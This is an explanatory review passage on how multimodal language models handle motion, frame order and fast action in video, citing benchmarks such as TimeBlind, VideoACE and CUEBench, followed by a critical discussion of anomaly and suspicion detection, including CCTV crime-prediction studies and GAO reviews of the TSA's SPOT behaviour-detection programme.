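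Some systems received a fixed set of up to 512 small frames, sampled at one per second. Others worked as agents that could use software tools to search the video, extract frames, and crop or enlarge them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a selection of systems from both groups.

| System | Input | All questions | Questions about time | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | fixed | 9.5 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
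| Molmo2-8B | fixed | 19.0 | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | fixed | 56.8 | 56.2 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | tools | 54.7 | 59.1 | 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | tools | 70.6 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | tools | 71.5 | 77.7 | 20.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | tools | 79.3 | 83.7 | 18.7 |
| Human volunteers | video | 55.0 | 68.0 | 17.5 |

Three of the agents did better than the volunteers, including on questions about time. Access to the video also raised their scores far more than it does on many ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gained 60.6 points. These results are much stronger evidence that a model followed the events than a high score on EgoSchema, because the selection removed most of the easy shortcuts.

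The way questions were selected also affects the comparison between models. Song and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to remove questions it could answer without the full video. This partly explains its low score, and other small models may fail on similar questions. Claude Opus 5 checked the answers, which may have raised its score, since questions were less likely to be kept if it disagreed with the official answer. GPT-6 Astra came first without this advantage.

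Tools raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy by 19.8 points on matched questions. The three best agents nearly always arranged frames in grids so they could compare many moments side by side. GPT-6 Astra more often jumped to particular times, while the two Claude models more often cropped and enlarged parts of the picture.

One question shows a reversed video of a butterfly emerging from its chrysalis and asks what transformation is taking place. All nine open models in the test, and Claude Opus 5 with fixed frames, answered that the insect becomes a butterfly. The three best agents, including Claude Opus 5 with tools, correctly answered that the butterfly turns back into the insect in the cocoon.

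Another question uses about five minutes of video of someone moving through a furniture store and asks how many price tags they have touched since closing a drawer. The correct answer is 4. Claude Opus 5 with fixed frames answered 3, and all three agents answered 1.

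## How well do multimodal language models follow motion, order and fast action?

The agents that did best on Video-Index could return to a video and extract more frames. Most multimodal language models instead answer from a fixed sample, often one frame per second, and a fast movement can begin and end between two of those frames. A model can therefore answer a question about motion wrongly because the sample left out the evidence or because the model failed to use evidence it received.

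### From video to tokens

Software usually selects frames from the video before the model receives anything. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models default to one frame per second, and tbreak (2026) reports the same default for the fixed-rate mode of Google's Gemini models. Some leading models accept only still images, so the user has to extract the frames. The encoder then turns each frame into tokens for the language model. The software may also add each frame's time as text, such as "00:07", so that the model can connect the frame with a moment in the video.

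Sampling only some of a video's frames keeps the number of tokens manageable. *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that InternVideo2.5, a small open model, starts with 1,024 tokens for every four frames, or 256 per frame. At that rate, a one-minute video needs 368,640 tokens at 24 frames per second and 15,360 at one frame per second. InternVideo2.5 then merges the 1,024 tokens for each group of four frames into 64.

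Suppose a kick takes 0.9 seconds. A video sampled at 1 fps contains at most one frame of it, and if the kick starts at a random moment, there is a 10% chance that the video contains none. An event that lasts d seconds is certain to span at least n frames only if the frame rate is n/d or higher. Showing a change takes at least two frames, and guaranteeing two frames of the kick requires a rate of at least 2/0.9, or about 2.2 fps. Sampling at 5 fps guarantees at least four frames, and sampling at 24 fps guarantees at least 21.

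Sampling can also hide repeated movements. If someone shakes a cup exactly once a second, frames sampled at 1 fps all show the cup in the same position, so it looks still. A single event is easier to infer from the frames before and after it. If a cup is upright in one frame and on its side in the next, it must have fallen over in between, although the frames may not show who knocked it.

### Two videos, two questions

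Li and colleagues built TimeBlind from 600 minimal pairs of videos averaging about 8.5 seconds each. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions, and the right answer to each question is different for the two videos. The researchers or their helpers recorded more than half of the videos, and the rest come from the internet and from simulations.

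TimeBlind asks two questions about each of two videos, and its main score counts the pair as solved only if all four answers are right. Every question has two options, so guessing solves (1/2)⁴ of the pairs, or about 6.3%. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the models with 48.2%, followed by GPT-5 with 46.3%, while people solved 98.2%.

Scores are much higher when each answer is counted separately, at 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.3% for GPT-5. This is because a model that can't tell the two videos in a pair apart, and gives the same answer for both, still gets one right. A model that solved 48.2% of the pairs and gave identical answers in all the others would score 48.2 + 51.8/2 = 74.1%, only about 2 points below Gemini 3 Pro. An accuracy of 76% on this test therefore means that the model could fully distinguish the videos in only about half the pairs.

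The hardest questions were about how something happened, for example how fast or how forcefully. Gemini 3 Pro solved 37.3% of these pairs and GPT-5 solved 32.4%. On questions about how events relate, such as whether two actions overlap or which one caused the other, they solved 58.3% and 48.4%. People scored nearly perfectly, so few of the questions can have been ambiguous, even though judgements of force are partly subjective.

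GPT-5 needed the frames in order. When Li and colleagues shuffled them, it solved only 3.0% of the pairs, and its ordinary accuracy fell to 49.6%. It solved 4.5% of the pairs with one random frame and 1.5% without any video. All three pair scores are below the 6.3% expected from guessing because a model that gives the same answer for both videos can't solve any pair.

Li and colleagues also tested whether more frames would help. The table shows the percentage of pairs solved.

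| Model | 1 fps | 5 fps | 10 fps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 49.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8 | 35.0 | 26.5 |

At 5 fps, a typical TimeBlind video provides about 42 frames, which should be enough to tell shaking from holding still. The extra frames raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 8 points, less than a sixth of the gap between its score and people's, and most of that gain disappeared at 10 fps. Longer reasoning before answering also helped somewhat, raising Qwen3-VL-235B from 25.6% to 36.1% and GPT-5 from 46.7% to 50.0% on a random 30% of the data.

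All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents with tools beat human volunteers on the Video-Index questions about time, so the best current systems would probably score higher on TimeBlind too.

### Choosing the missing middle

TimeBlind's questions are written, but in *TempCloze*, Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used video clips as the answer options. They cut a segment from the middle of each of 1,521 videos and asked models to pick it out of four candidate clips. The model receives 16 frames from each clip (the beginning, the ending and the four candidates), or 96 in total.

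All the wrong candidates come from the same video as the right one, so scenery is little help. There are three tests for each video:

- **Content:** the wrong clips show other stretches of the video.
- **Timing:** the wrong clips start too early, start too late, or run too long at both ends.
- **Progression:** the wrong clips play the right stretch backwards, rearrange its parts, or repeat one short part.

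The table shows percentage accuracy for a selection of the 31 models. People's scores come from 100 of the videos.

| | Content | Timing | Progression | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Seed1.8, with reasoning | 95.1 | 76.9 | 93.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 90.7 | 76.3 | 90.2 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1 | 37.4 | 65.2 | 21.2 |
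| Claude 4.6 Opus | 49.5 | 39.3 | 62.9 | 18.9 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 1.6 |

Seed1.8, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, was about as good as people at content and nearly as good at progression. It did much worse on timing, as did most of the other models. The typical mistake was choosing the clip that runs too long, which made up 75% of Seed1.8's timing errors when it didn't use extended reasoning.

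Suppose a 60-second video is missing seconds 20 to 38. The overlong candidate runs from second 11 to second 47, so it repeats the last nine seconds of the opening clip and the first nine of the closing clip. A model can reject it by detecting the repeated footage, without analysing any motion. Timing errors on TempCloze therefore seem to come largely from a failure to compare clips closely, and they are weaker evidence about motion than the progression scores are.

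Four models became less accurate at timing when Pei and colleagues raised the number of frames per clip from 8 to 20. They used the 150 instances that the most models had got wrong. On the other two tests, the stronger models held steady or improved slightly. Timing depends on the frames next to the gap, and a larger sample surrounds them with others that look much the same.

The models' choices on these hard instances also changed with the order of the candidates. When Pei and colleagues presented the same four candidates in different orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its choice at least once in 55.4% of cases, although its overall accuracy varied by less than 4 percentage points.

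### Are these models blind to order?

In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models short videos of people's faces, with the frames in order and then shuffled, and asked which emotion the person was showing. Shuffling hardly changed the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, went from 0.601 to 0.578 on one of the two datasets, and Qwen3-VL's went from 0.551 to 0.554. Shuffling lowered the scores of two specialised emotion classifiers by 15% to 16%. Agarwal and colleagues infer that language models treat a video as a "bag of frames", and that the models' architecture is the cause.

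Hanif and colleagues got a different result with GRIP-V, a benchmark of computer-generated clips of things like turning gears, poured liquids and objects moving behind a screen. The program that draws each clip also computes the answers, and 81% of the questions are about how events unfold, such as which shape appeared first. They tested eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, without extended reasoning.

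The best model on GRIP-V, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 55.6% of the questions correctly. Always choosing the most common answer letter would get 28.1% right. GRIP-V adjusts for this by scoring models as (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is that baseline, which gives Qwen3.6-27B about 38 points out of 100. On a sample of the questions, people were right 91.2% of the time and Qwen3.6-27B 61.1%.

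Hanif and colleagues then gave three models the same 16 frames of each clip, once in order and once shuffled. With shuffled frames, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 10.6 adjusted points lower, losing roughly a third of its margin over the baseline, and Gemma-4-31B scored 10.1 points lower, losing more than two fifths of its margin. The much weaker Gemma-4-12B lost only 1.5 points. The two stronger models may depend on order more than these losses suggest, because every clip has a clock in the corner that a model could use to put shuffled frames back in sequence.

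Some multimodal language models can use the order of frames on some tasks. GPT-5's score on TimeBlind fell to chance when the frames were shuffled. In the Video-Index audit, shuffling also lowered a small Qwen3-VL model's score on questions about temporal order, but it barely changed the model's emotion scores.

The emotion task probably explains much of the difference. A smile is recognisable in a single frame, wherever that frame comes in the sequence. Agarwal and colleagues stress the importance of micro-expressions, but these last only 0.25 to 0.5 seconds, so at 1 fps each appears in at most one frame and shuffling can't disturb it. As in any shuffling test, the specialised classifiers may also have lost accuracy partly because the input looked unnatural.

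However, a model can use the order of events without being able to reason about them. GRIP-V's hardest questions ask what would have happened if, for example, the first gear had turned the other way. Eight of the eleven models scored within 6 adjusted points of the baseline on these questions.

Some GRIP-V clips also contain one broken rule, such as an illegal chess move. Qwen3.6-27B and two other models missed all 25 illegal moves because they almost always answered that nothing had gone wrong. Another two models reported violations so often that they were right about fewer than a fifth of the clips with no broken rule.

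### Fast action and a second look

*VideoACE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the fast movements that frame sampling tends to miss. It has 1,000 four-option questions about 100 silent clips of sports, fights, dance and similar action, most of them nearly a minute long. The stretch of video that decides the answer has a median length of 0.90 seconds. One question asks whether a right-hand rod moves up before or after a left-hand rod moves down. Both movements happen between 10.45 and 10.93 seconds, so frames taken on whole seconds would miss them.

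Each model first answered from a 1 fps view. In a second test, it started from the same view but could ask to see parts of the video again, at up to 24 fps, as still frames or enlarged. It had up to three rounds and could make up to six requests in each of the first two. Scores are percentage accuracy.

| Model | All questions, 1 fps | All questions, with tools | Counting, 1 fps | Counting, with tools |
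|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80.8 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.4 | 86.4 | 42.9 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.6 | 79.8 | 36.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 63.5 | 76.2 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 56.3 | 59.3 | 42.9 | 46.4 |

Counting was the hardest kind of question at 1 fps for every model. When a model counts kicks, missing one is enough to make the answer wrong. All three Gemini models also gained most from the tools on counting, although there were only 84 counting questions.

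Gemini 4 Argon also wrote the benchmark's questions, after describing each clip at 24 fps. People reviewed the questions, but the model still had an advantage because it was tested on details it had picked out itself. If it described a clip incorrectly and the reviewers didn't notice, the official answer contains the same mistake. Each model's gain from using the tools is better evidence than Gemini 4 Argon's lead over the others.

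Its 80.8% at 1 fps is surprisingly high, since sampling at that rate usually captures at most one frame of the decisive moment. Some answers are probably visible in a single frame, and others may be guessable from the options. Zhang and colleagues did remove one obvious clue, the length of the correct option. It was the longest in 42.7% of the questions in the first draft, but in only 8.5% after another model rewrote the options.

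On 1 September 2026, Google added inspection on demand to three of its smaller commercial models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. The model chooses which parts of a video to examine, at what speed, and whether to use the frames, the sound or the transcript. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) reports up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better quality.

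Those two maximums come from different tests. In the long-video test with the 88% saving, tokens per question fell from 397,600 to 47,700, while accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 88.5% (PPC Land, 2026). The main benefit for long videos, then, is that the model can skip most of the footage. On VideoACE's short clips, where a 1 fps view is already cheap, the tools raised the estimated cost of running Gemini 4 Argon from about $13 to $72.

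### When a second look helps

A second look can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. All five models correctly answered one VideoACE question about the position of a man's arms and legs at 1 fps, but got it wrong after inspecting the moment more closely.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Video Agents*, separate the two effects. If a is a model's accuracy before it uses the tools, r the share of its wrong answers that it then corrects, and d the share of its right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

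(1 − a)r − ad

This second paper's results for fast actions match VideoACE's and help to explain them, but both papers come from the same team, so this isn't independent confirmation. Qwen3.8-Flash got 635 of the 1,000 questions right at 1 fps. With tools, it corrected 217 of its 365 errors but changed 90 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 127 questions, or 12.7 percentage points. Qwen3.7-Flash corrected about 146 errors but got 116 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

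Bad tool use wasn't the main reason Qwen3.7-Flash gained little. Of the 116 answers that went from right to wrong, 112 were wrong in the first round, before the model received any new footage, so those changes must have come from the longer prompt or from random variation. The model also stopped after the first round in 55.7% of the question groups.

The formula also shows why accurate models have less to gain. A model that is right 90% of the time and corrects 30% of its errors gains 3 percentage points from those corrections. If it also changes more than about 3.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, its overall accuracy falls.

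Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On Video-MME-v2, the tools raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 74.6% to 78.3%, while Qwen3.7-Flash corrected 250 wrong answers but got 250 previously correct ones wrong. Gemini 3.6 Flash's score fell by 1.2 points on TempCompass, which tests understanding of speed, direction and order.

### Which failures more frames can fix

Many errors about brief contacts and repeated movements come from too few frames. Gemini 4 Argon's first-round accuracy in the tool test was 79.9%, below its 80.8% in the ordinary test, so its whole gain came after it received the requested footage. It also had more time to reason in the later rounds, but the especially large gains on counting are what one would expect if the sampled frames had missed some repetitions.

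Sampling the whole video more densely is a poor remedy because it adds many unhelpful frames along with the useful ones. The models tested in TimeBlind did best at 5 fps and worse at 10. Agarwal and colleagues found that two models also classified emotions best at around 5 fps, and did worse at the highest rates than at 1 fps. Describing the skipped frames in words worked better. When Qwen2.5-VL wrote short summaries of the movement between sampled frames and used them to classify the emotion, its F1 score rose from 0.455 to 0.482 on one dataset and from 0.245 to 0.273 on the other. Inspection on demand has a similar advantage because it adds dense frames only for the moments that matter.

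Models make other errors even when they have the frames. Gemini 4 Argon still got 31% of VideoACE's counting questions wrong with the tools. On Video-MME-v2, Gemini 3.8 Flash with tools scored 86.9% on questions about order but 59.2% on questions about action and motion. At least for this model, recognising how a movement was made now seems harder than recognising which event came first.

Some errors have little to do with time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.60 for happiness but only 0.09 for helplessness, and across eleven emotions its scores tended to be higher for those named more often in English books (a correlation of 0.79). Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the model had too few examples of the rarer emotions in training, a problem that extra frames wouldn't fix.

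Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, distinguish two further kinds of failure. In the first, the model never encodes the relevant information. They asked 12 models whether a camera was panning left or right, tilting up or down, or zooming in or out, and half did no better than guessing among the six movements.

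Another test in the same study replaced each frame with four copies, each showing a different set of narrow strips that made up about 19% of the picture. People can combine the strips with almost no difficulty. The models' accuracy stayed between 0% and 12% across several versions of the masking, even though the models received four times as many frames.

In the second kind of failure, the model encodes the information, but its expectations override it. For example, a model may describe a reversed video as if it were playing forwards. Sethuraman and colleagues trained simple classifiers on internal features from different stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For failures of this kind, the classifiers could recover the right answer from the encoder's features but not from the language model's last layers. For the first kind, they did little better than chance at every stage.

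The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the encoder never captured the information, the model needs a better encoder, or training that makes the encoder combine frames. If the information was captured, the language model has to learn to use it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with V-JEPA-LM, training on questions about altered copies of the same video taught the language model to use information about speed.

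## What makes behaviour anomalous or suspicious, and can it be seen?

A model that follows every movement in a video still needs a standard for deciding what should raise an alarm. People call behaviour "anomalous" for at least three different reasons:

- It is rare for the place and time. If b is the behaviour and s is the scene, including the hour, b is rare when its probability P(b | s) is below some threshold.
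- It belongs to a list of harmful acts, such as fighting, theft or arson.
- It is suspicious, meaning that an observer thinks the person intends to do harm.

Rarity can be estimated by counting, and someone has to choose what goes on the list. Suspicion is an inference about purpose, like the guess that a man looking into parked cars is a thief. The same behaviour often gets different answers:

| Behaviour | Rare there? | Harmful act? | Suspicious? |
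|---|---|---|---|
| Boxers fight in the ring | No | Only if the list ignores the setting | No |
| Spectators fight in the audience | Yes | Yes | The harm is already visible |
| Someone waits 20 minutes at a bus stop | No | No | No |
| Someone waits 20 minutes at a loading bay at night | Usually | No | Perhaps |
| Someone turns cartwheels across a station concourse | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrians cross against the light at a busy junction | No | A minor offence | No |

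The boxing example comes from Mumcu and colleagues, who point out that recent detectors tend to flag the fight in the ring because they respond to the type of action. A detector of rare behaviour would ignore that fight if its training footage included earlier bouts, but it would flag the cartwheels. It would miss the pedestrians crossing against the light if 40 an hour did so in the training footage, because it would have learned to treat that as normal.

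A person waiting in the loading bay is harder to judge. Waiting there is unusual, which may be a good reason for a guard to look, but the person could be a driver waiting for paperwork. Most people who do unusual things have harmless reasons, so rarity alone is weak evidence of harmful intent.

Rarity also depends on how detailed the description of the behaviour is. A person walking past a camera is common, but a person in a green coat walking past with two umbrellas may never have happened there before. Almost any event is unique if described in enough detail. Developers therefore have to choose which details count, for example speed and direction but not coat colour, and that choice partly determines what the detector flags as anomalous.

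### Context and location

Whether behaviour is normal can depend on what surrounds it or on exactly where it happens. Mumcu and colleagues call these context dependence and location dependence. For example, people walk on pavements but not on top of cars, and cars drive on roads but not on pavements. A model can learn these facts about context from one set of cameras and apply them to another.

Location dependence means that whether an action is anomalous depends on where in a particular scene it happens. Suppose a camera overlooks a lawn, and 300 people a day take a short cut across the left half while nobody walks on the right half. Walking on grass is common in this scene, so a model that detects only that a person is on grass will treat both halves alike. To learn that people almost never walk on the right half, the model needs footage of that lawn. The same is true of a street where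 drivers park in some places and not in others. Mumcu and colleagues argue that recent research has neglected such scene-specific knowledge.

Knowing where an action happens helps estimate how rare it is, but not whether it is harmful. Someone walking on the right half of the lawn may just be fetching a ball.

### CUEBench: the same act, normal or not

Whether an act belongs on a list of harmful acts can also depend on context. Climbing a cliff is normal with safety gear but dangerous without any protection. *CUEBENCH* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such cases. It distinguishes 18 absolute anomalies, such as vandalism and traffic accidents, which are anomalous in any setting, from 14 conditional ones, such as climbing and crossing a road, which are anomalous only in some circumstances.

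Each label combines an event with a scene and further details, called attributes. "Crossing road, zebra crossing, green light" is normal, while "crossing road, road, pedestrian jaywalking" is an anomaly. With 174 scenes and 198 attributes, the benchmark has 1,443 distinct combinations:

- 840 involve an absolute anomaly.
- 409 involve a conditional event in circumstances that make it anomalous.
- 194 involve a conditional event in circumstances that make it normal.

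CUEBench's 2,950 videos come from YouTube, last between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, and total 54.5 hours. The labelled events, normal and anomalous, take up about 62% of that time. CUEBench therefore tests whether a model can apply rules about safety and conduct in context, not whether it can learn what is rare at one camera.

The table gives results for four of the eleven multimodal language models that Yu and colleagues tested. The first four columns measure how close the model's answer is in meaning to the correct one. In the taxonomy column, an answer gets credit only if it is close to the correct one in a tree of categories, whose top level separates anomalies from normal behaviour. The last column measures how well the video segments the model marks as anomalous overlap with the correct segments. All scores are out of 100.

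| Model | Event | Scene | Attributes | Anomaly in context | Anomaly, taxonomy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.4 | 59.9 | 19.6 | 39.3 | 3.1 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 41.7 | 38.3 | 33.8 | 1.5 | 23.2 |
| Video-Chat-R1 | 33.1 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 14.2 | 0.5 | 9.3 |
| CUE-R1 | 73.2 | 82.3 | 68.1 | 67.7 | 7.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring formula makes these numbers hard to interpret. If a model gives r answers and there are t correct ones, the formula pairs them up, adds the similarities of the pairs and divides by r × t. Two perfect answers to a question with two correct ones would score (1 + 1)/(2 × 2) = 0.5. The test videos contain 1.68 labelled combinations on average, so if Yu and colleagues used the formula as printed, even a perfect model would fall well short of 100 on some tasks. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging how well any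 one model performs.

CUE-R1 is Yu and colleagues' own model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training on CUEBench videos, which gives it an advantage over the other models. It still had to generalise to some extent, because the training videos contain only 440 of the 1,443 combinations in the test videos.

In a separate test, CLIP, the image-text model, scored 35.1% on naming events and 10.7% on recognising anomalies in context. This is a rough measure of how much harder it is to judge an event than to name it, since some of the gap probably comes from having more possible answers. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the Gemini model is from 2024, so current models may do much better.

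### Predicting trouble from CCTV

Suspicion is partly a prediction about what someone will do next. Researchers have tested such predictions by stopping real CCTV recordings just before a crime and asking viewers what will happen.

*What happens next?* (Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues, 2004) used 100 scenes from British towns and cities. Eighteen led to fights or vandalism, 18 were similar but led to no crime, and 64 were other harmless scenes. Fifty professional observers and 50 people without experience rated the scenes on a six-point scale. Both groups could distinguish the scenes that led to crime from the similar ones, mainly by gestures and body position, and the professionals did no better than the people without experience.

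Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour* reports that CCTV operators were right 69.5% of the time on the crime scenes and their matches, and students 72%. It also describes a smaller study, Grant and Williams's *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour* (2011), in which 12 operators were right about 55.5% of clips and 12 other people about 46.5%. Half of those clips led to a crime, so guessing would give 50%. The more accurate viewers in that study were more aware of which people in a scene belonged together.

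Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that earlier tests had hidden the benefits of experience. Troscianko and colleagues had frozen the last frame, which gave inexperienced viewers time to find clues they had missed. In the new study, 30 police officers and 30 members of the public watched 20 clips from Nottingham, half of which stopped just before an assault, a theft or criminal damage. For half the viewers, the last frame stayed on the screen for three seconds; for the others, the screen went black.

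Viewers correctly judged 73% of the crime clips and 65% of the others. Police officers were more likely than the public to predict a crime, whether or not one followed. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson separated this bias from the ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart. They found only weak evidence that police were better at telling them apart when the screen went black (p = 0.078), and no police advantage when the frame stayed visible. Police were somewhat better at choosing which of four crimes was about to happen (55.7% correct, compared with 49.6% for the public).

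These results show that people can predict some trouble, but only just before it starts. In one clip, a man walks up to a group and draws back his arm to throw a punch. Recognising the start of a punch is much easier than telling from how a man walks through a station that he plans to hit someone in ten minutes.

Crimes are also far less common in ordinary footage than in these tests. Suppose 1 clip in 1,000 leads to a crime. Out of 100,000 clips, viewers as accurate as those in the Nottingham test would raise 73 correct alarms and about 35,000 false ones, so roughly 1 alarm in 480 would be right. The harmless Nottingham clips were chosen to resemble the crime clips, so viewers would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary footage. But even if they flagged only 1% of harmless clips, about 14 out of 15 alarms would be false.

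### Looking for intent at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs passenger screening at US airports, made a much larger attempt to read intention from behaviour. In 2007 it introduced a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) at 42 airports. By 2012 it had spent about $900 million on the programme and had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports.

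Officers learned to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear or deception and other indicators, and used a points system to decide whom to stop. They typically watched each passenger for less than 30 seconds. If a passenger's points reached a threshold, officers searched the person and their bags and started a casual conversation. They called the police if the passenger had more points or if they discovered something such as a forged document.

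*Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined two years of records from 49 airports, in which officers referred passengers for extra screening about 61,000 times. Officers passed about 8,700 of these referrals to the police, who made 365 arrests, or 0.6% of the original referrals. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, forged documents and undeclared currency. These figures don't measure how many dangerous passengers the officers missed, and Transportation Security Administration officials said other agencies rarely told them how later investigations ended.

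Officers also differed in how they applied the signs. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said colleagues could interpret certain behaviours differently. Referrals ranged from 0 to 26 per officer for every 160 hours worked. The airport where an officer worked accounted for more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined, although passengers and conditions also differ between airports.

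GAO also looked at four reviews of research on lying, which together covered more than 400 studies. The reviews found that people judging deception from behaviour were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fidgeting, shifting posture and avoiding eye contact were only weakly related to deception.

The main evidence in favour of SPOT was a 2011 study for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. It compared 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT with 71,589 selected at random at 43 airports. Depending on the measure, SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely than random selection to identify "high-risk" passengers, such as those who had forged documents or were arrested.

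GAO found several problems with the comparison. Officers knew how each passenger had been selected, so they may have searched the random group less carefully. Some also ignored the random procedure, for example by calling out "seven" and stopping the seventh passenger.

The points system also biased the comparison of arrests. If officers search a passenger at 6 points and call the police at 10, a SPOT passenger starts the search with at least 6 points and needs at most 4 more, while a randomly selected passenger may start with 0 and need 10. The SPOT passenger is therefore more likely to meet a police officer and be arrested, even if both behave identically during the search. GAO concluded that SPOT's advantage in arrests could be considerably inflated.

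GAO also reanalysed records of 41 behavioural signs. Eighteen were associated with at least one high-risk outcome, but 20 were more common among passengers without one of those outcomes. GAO considered the records too unreliable to show whether the signs worked, so this result is weak evidence for or against them.

### The case for behaviour detection

DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. In its reply, printed in the 2013 report, DHS argued that most research on lying uses laboratory tests with little at stake, and that someone on a suicide mission may behave very differently. DHS also said that it had supporting research it couldn't publish for security reasons, that GAO had ignored what passengers said, and that removing one layer of security could weaken the others.

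GAO answered that the reviews included some high-stakes situations, such as police interviews with an accused murderer, and that it had examined the additional studies DHS provided. It also pointed out that officers talked to passengers after selecting them, so what passengers said couldn't justify the initial selection.

DHS argued that SPOT officers were looking for simple emotions such as fear and stress, and weren't trying to identify liars or terrorists directly. It cited a passage in a 2008 National Research Council report that found the strongest scientific support for links between behaviour and simple emotions, but weak support for links to deception and none for links to highly complex mental states. An officer may correctly see that a passenger is afraid without knowing whether the passenger is planning an attack, hates flying or is about to miss a connection. Under TSA's own strategic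 plan, behaviour detection was supposed to find people who intended to do harm, so the programme still needed evidence that detecting fear helped to identify them.

TSA later reduced the programme's funding and shortened its list of signs to 36. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reviewed all 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list and found valid evidence in only three, covering 8 of the 36 signs. Most of the other sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and medical web pages. In another 2017 report, GAO noted that TSA still had no data on how effective the programme was. Some signs may work, but after ten years of using the programme at airports, TSA had not shown that most of them did.

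### Asking models to see harm coming

*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multimodal language models can recognise danger before an incident. Its 1,648 videos cover car crashes, protests, arson and cruise ship collisions, along with harmless scenes of similar kinds. For each dangerous video, annotators marked the earliest stretch before the incident in which a person could see the raised risk. Models received only that stretch, at one frame per second, and had to answer whether there was a risk.

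Annotators were instructed not to make claims about what people are thinking. They had to write that a person is holding an object and moving quickly towards someone else, for example, rather than that the person intends to attack. Some labels still depend on intention, because setting fire to a building counts as arson only if it is deliberate.

Gemini 3 Flash did best overall. The table compares its F1 score with the score for answering "risk" every time.

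| Type of video | Videos | Gemini 3 Flash, F1 | Always "risk", F1 | People, F1 | Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash | 502 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 64% |
| Protest | 484 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 65% |
| Arson | 409 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Cruise-ship collision | 253 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 67% |

Answering "risk" every time gets a high F1 score because it catches every dangerous video and about half the videos are dangerous. Gemini's accuracy shows that it had only a limited ability to tell dangerous videos from the others. Luo and colleagues also favoured videos on which five other models had disagreed, which probably made the test harder for models in general.

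People scored far higher here than in the Nottingham study, probably because of how the researchers chose the clips. The RiskCueBench annotators could see the incident and then mark the clues that led up to it. Some of the harmless videos are also easy to tell apart from the dangerous ones. In one arson video, a man pours liquid around a room and takes out a lighter, while a harmless counterpart shows parents helping a girl light a birthday candle. The near-perfect human scores show that these clips contain visible clues, not that people can foresee most crimes.

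Reversing or shuffling the frames changed the models' average results by only 1–3%. The last frame alone was about as useful as the whole clip. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models mostly react to alarming details and make little use of the order of events.

The shuffling result is weaker evidence than it seems. The dangerous car-crash clips last 1.4 seconds on average, so at 1 fps many contain only one or two frames. Luo and colleagues repeated that part of the test at 10 fps, and frame order still made little difference. But the models scored close to what always answering "risk" would score, so they showed little skill that shuffling could reduce. Judging some of the clips also may not depend on frame order.

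Luo and colleagues examined 336 of Gemini's mistakes and found that the model missed or misread something visible in 57% of them. In one case, a car slid out of control on snow, but Gemini described an ordinary junction with working traffic lights and a yellow taxi. In 19% of the mistakes, Gemini detected enough but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, when a car ahead braked suddenly while the camera car was still approaching, Gemini mentioned the braking but answered that there was no risk, because no crash was visible.

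## How do video anomaly detectors work?

A video anomaly detector's training data mostly determines which events it gives high scores. That data may be uneventful footage, recordings that people labelled as containing an incident, or the text and pictures used to train a general-purpose language model. Some developers also train a multimodal language model further on anomalies so that it can explain and locate them.

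### Rebuilding normal video

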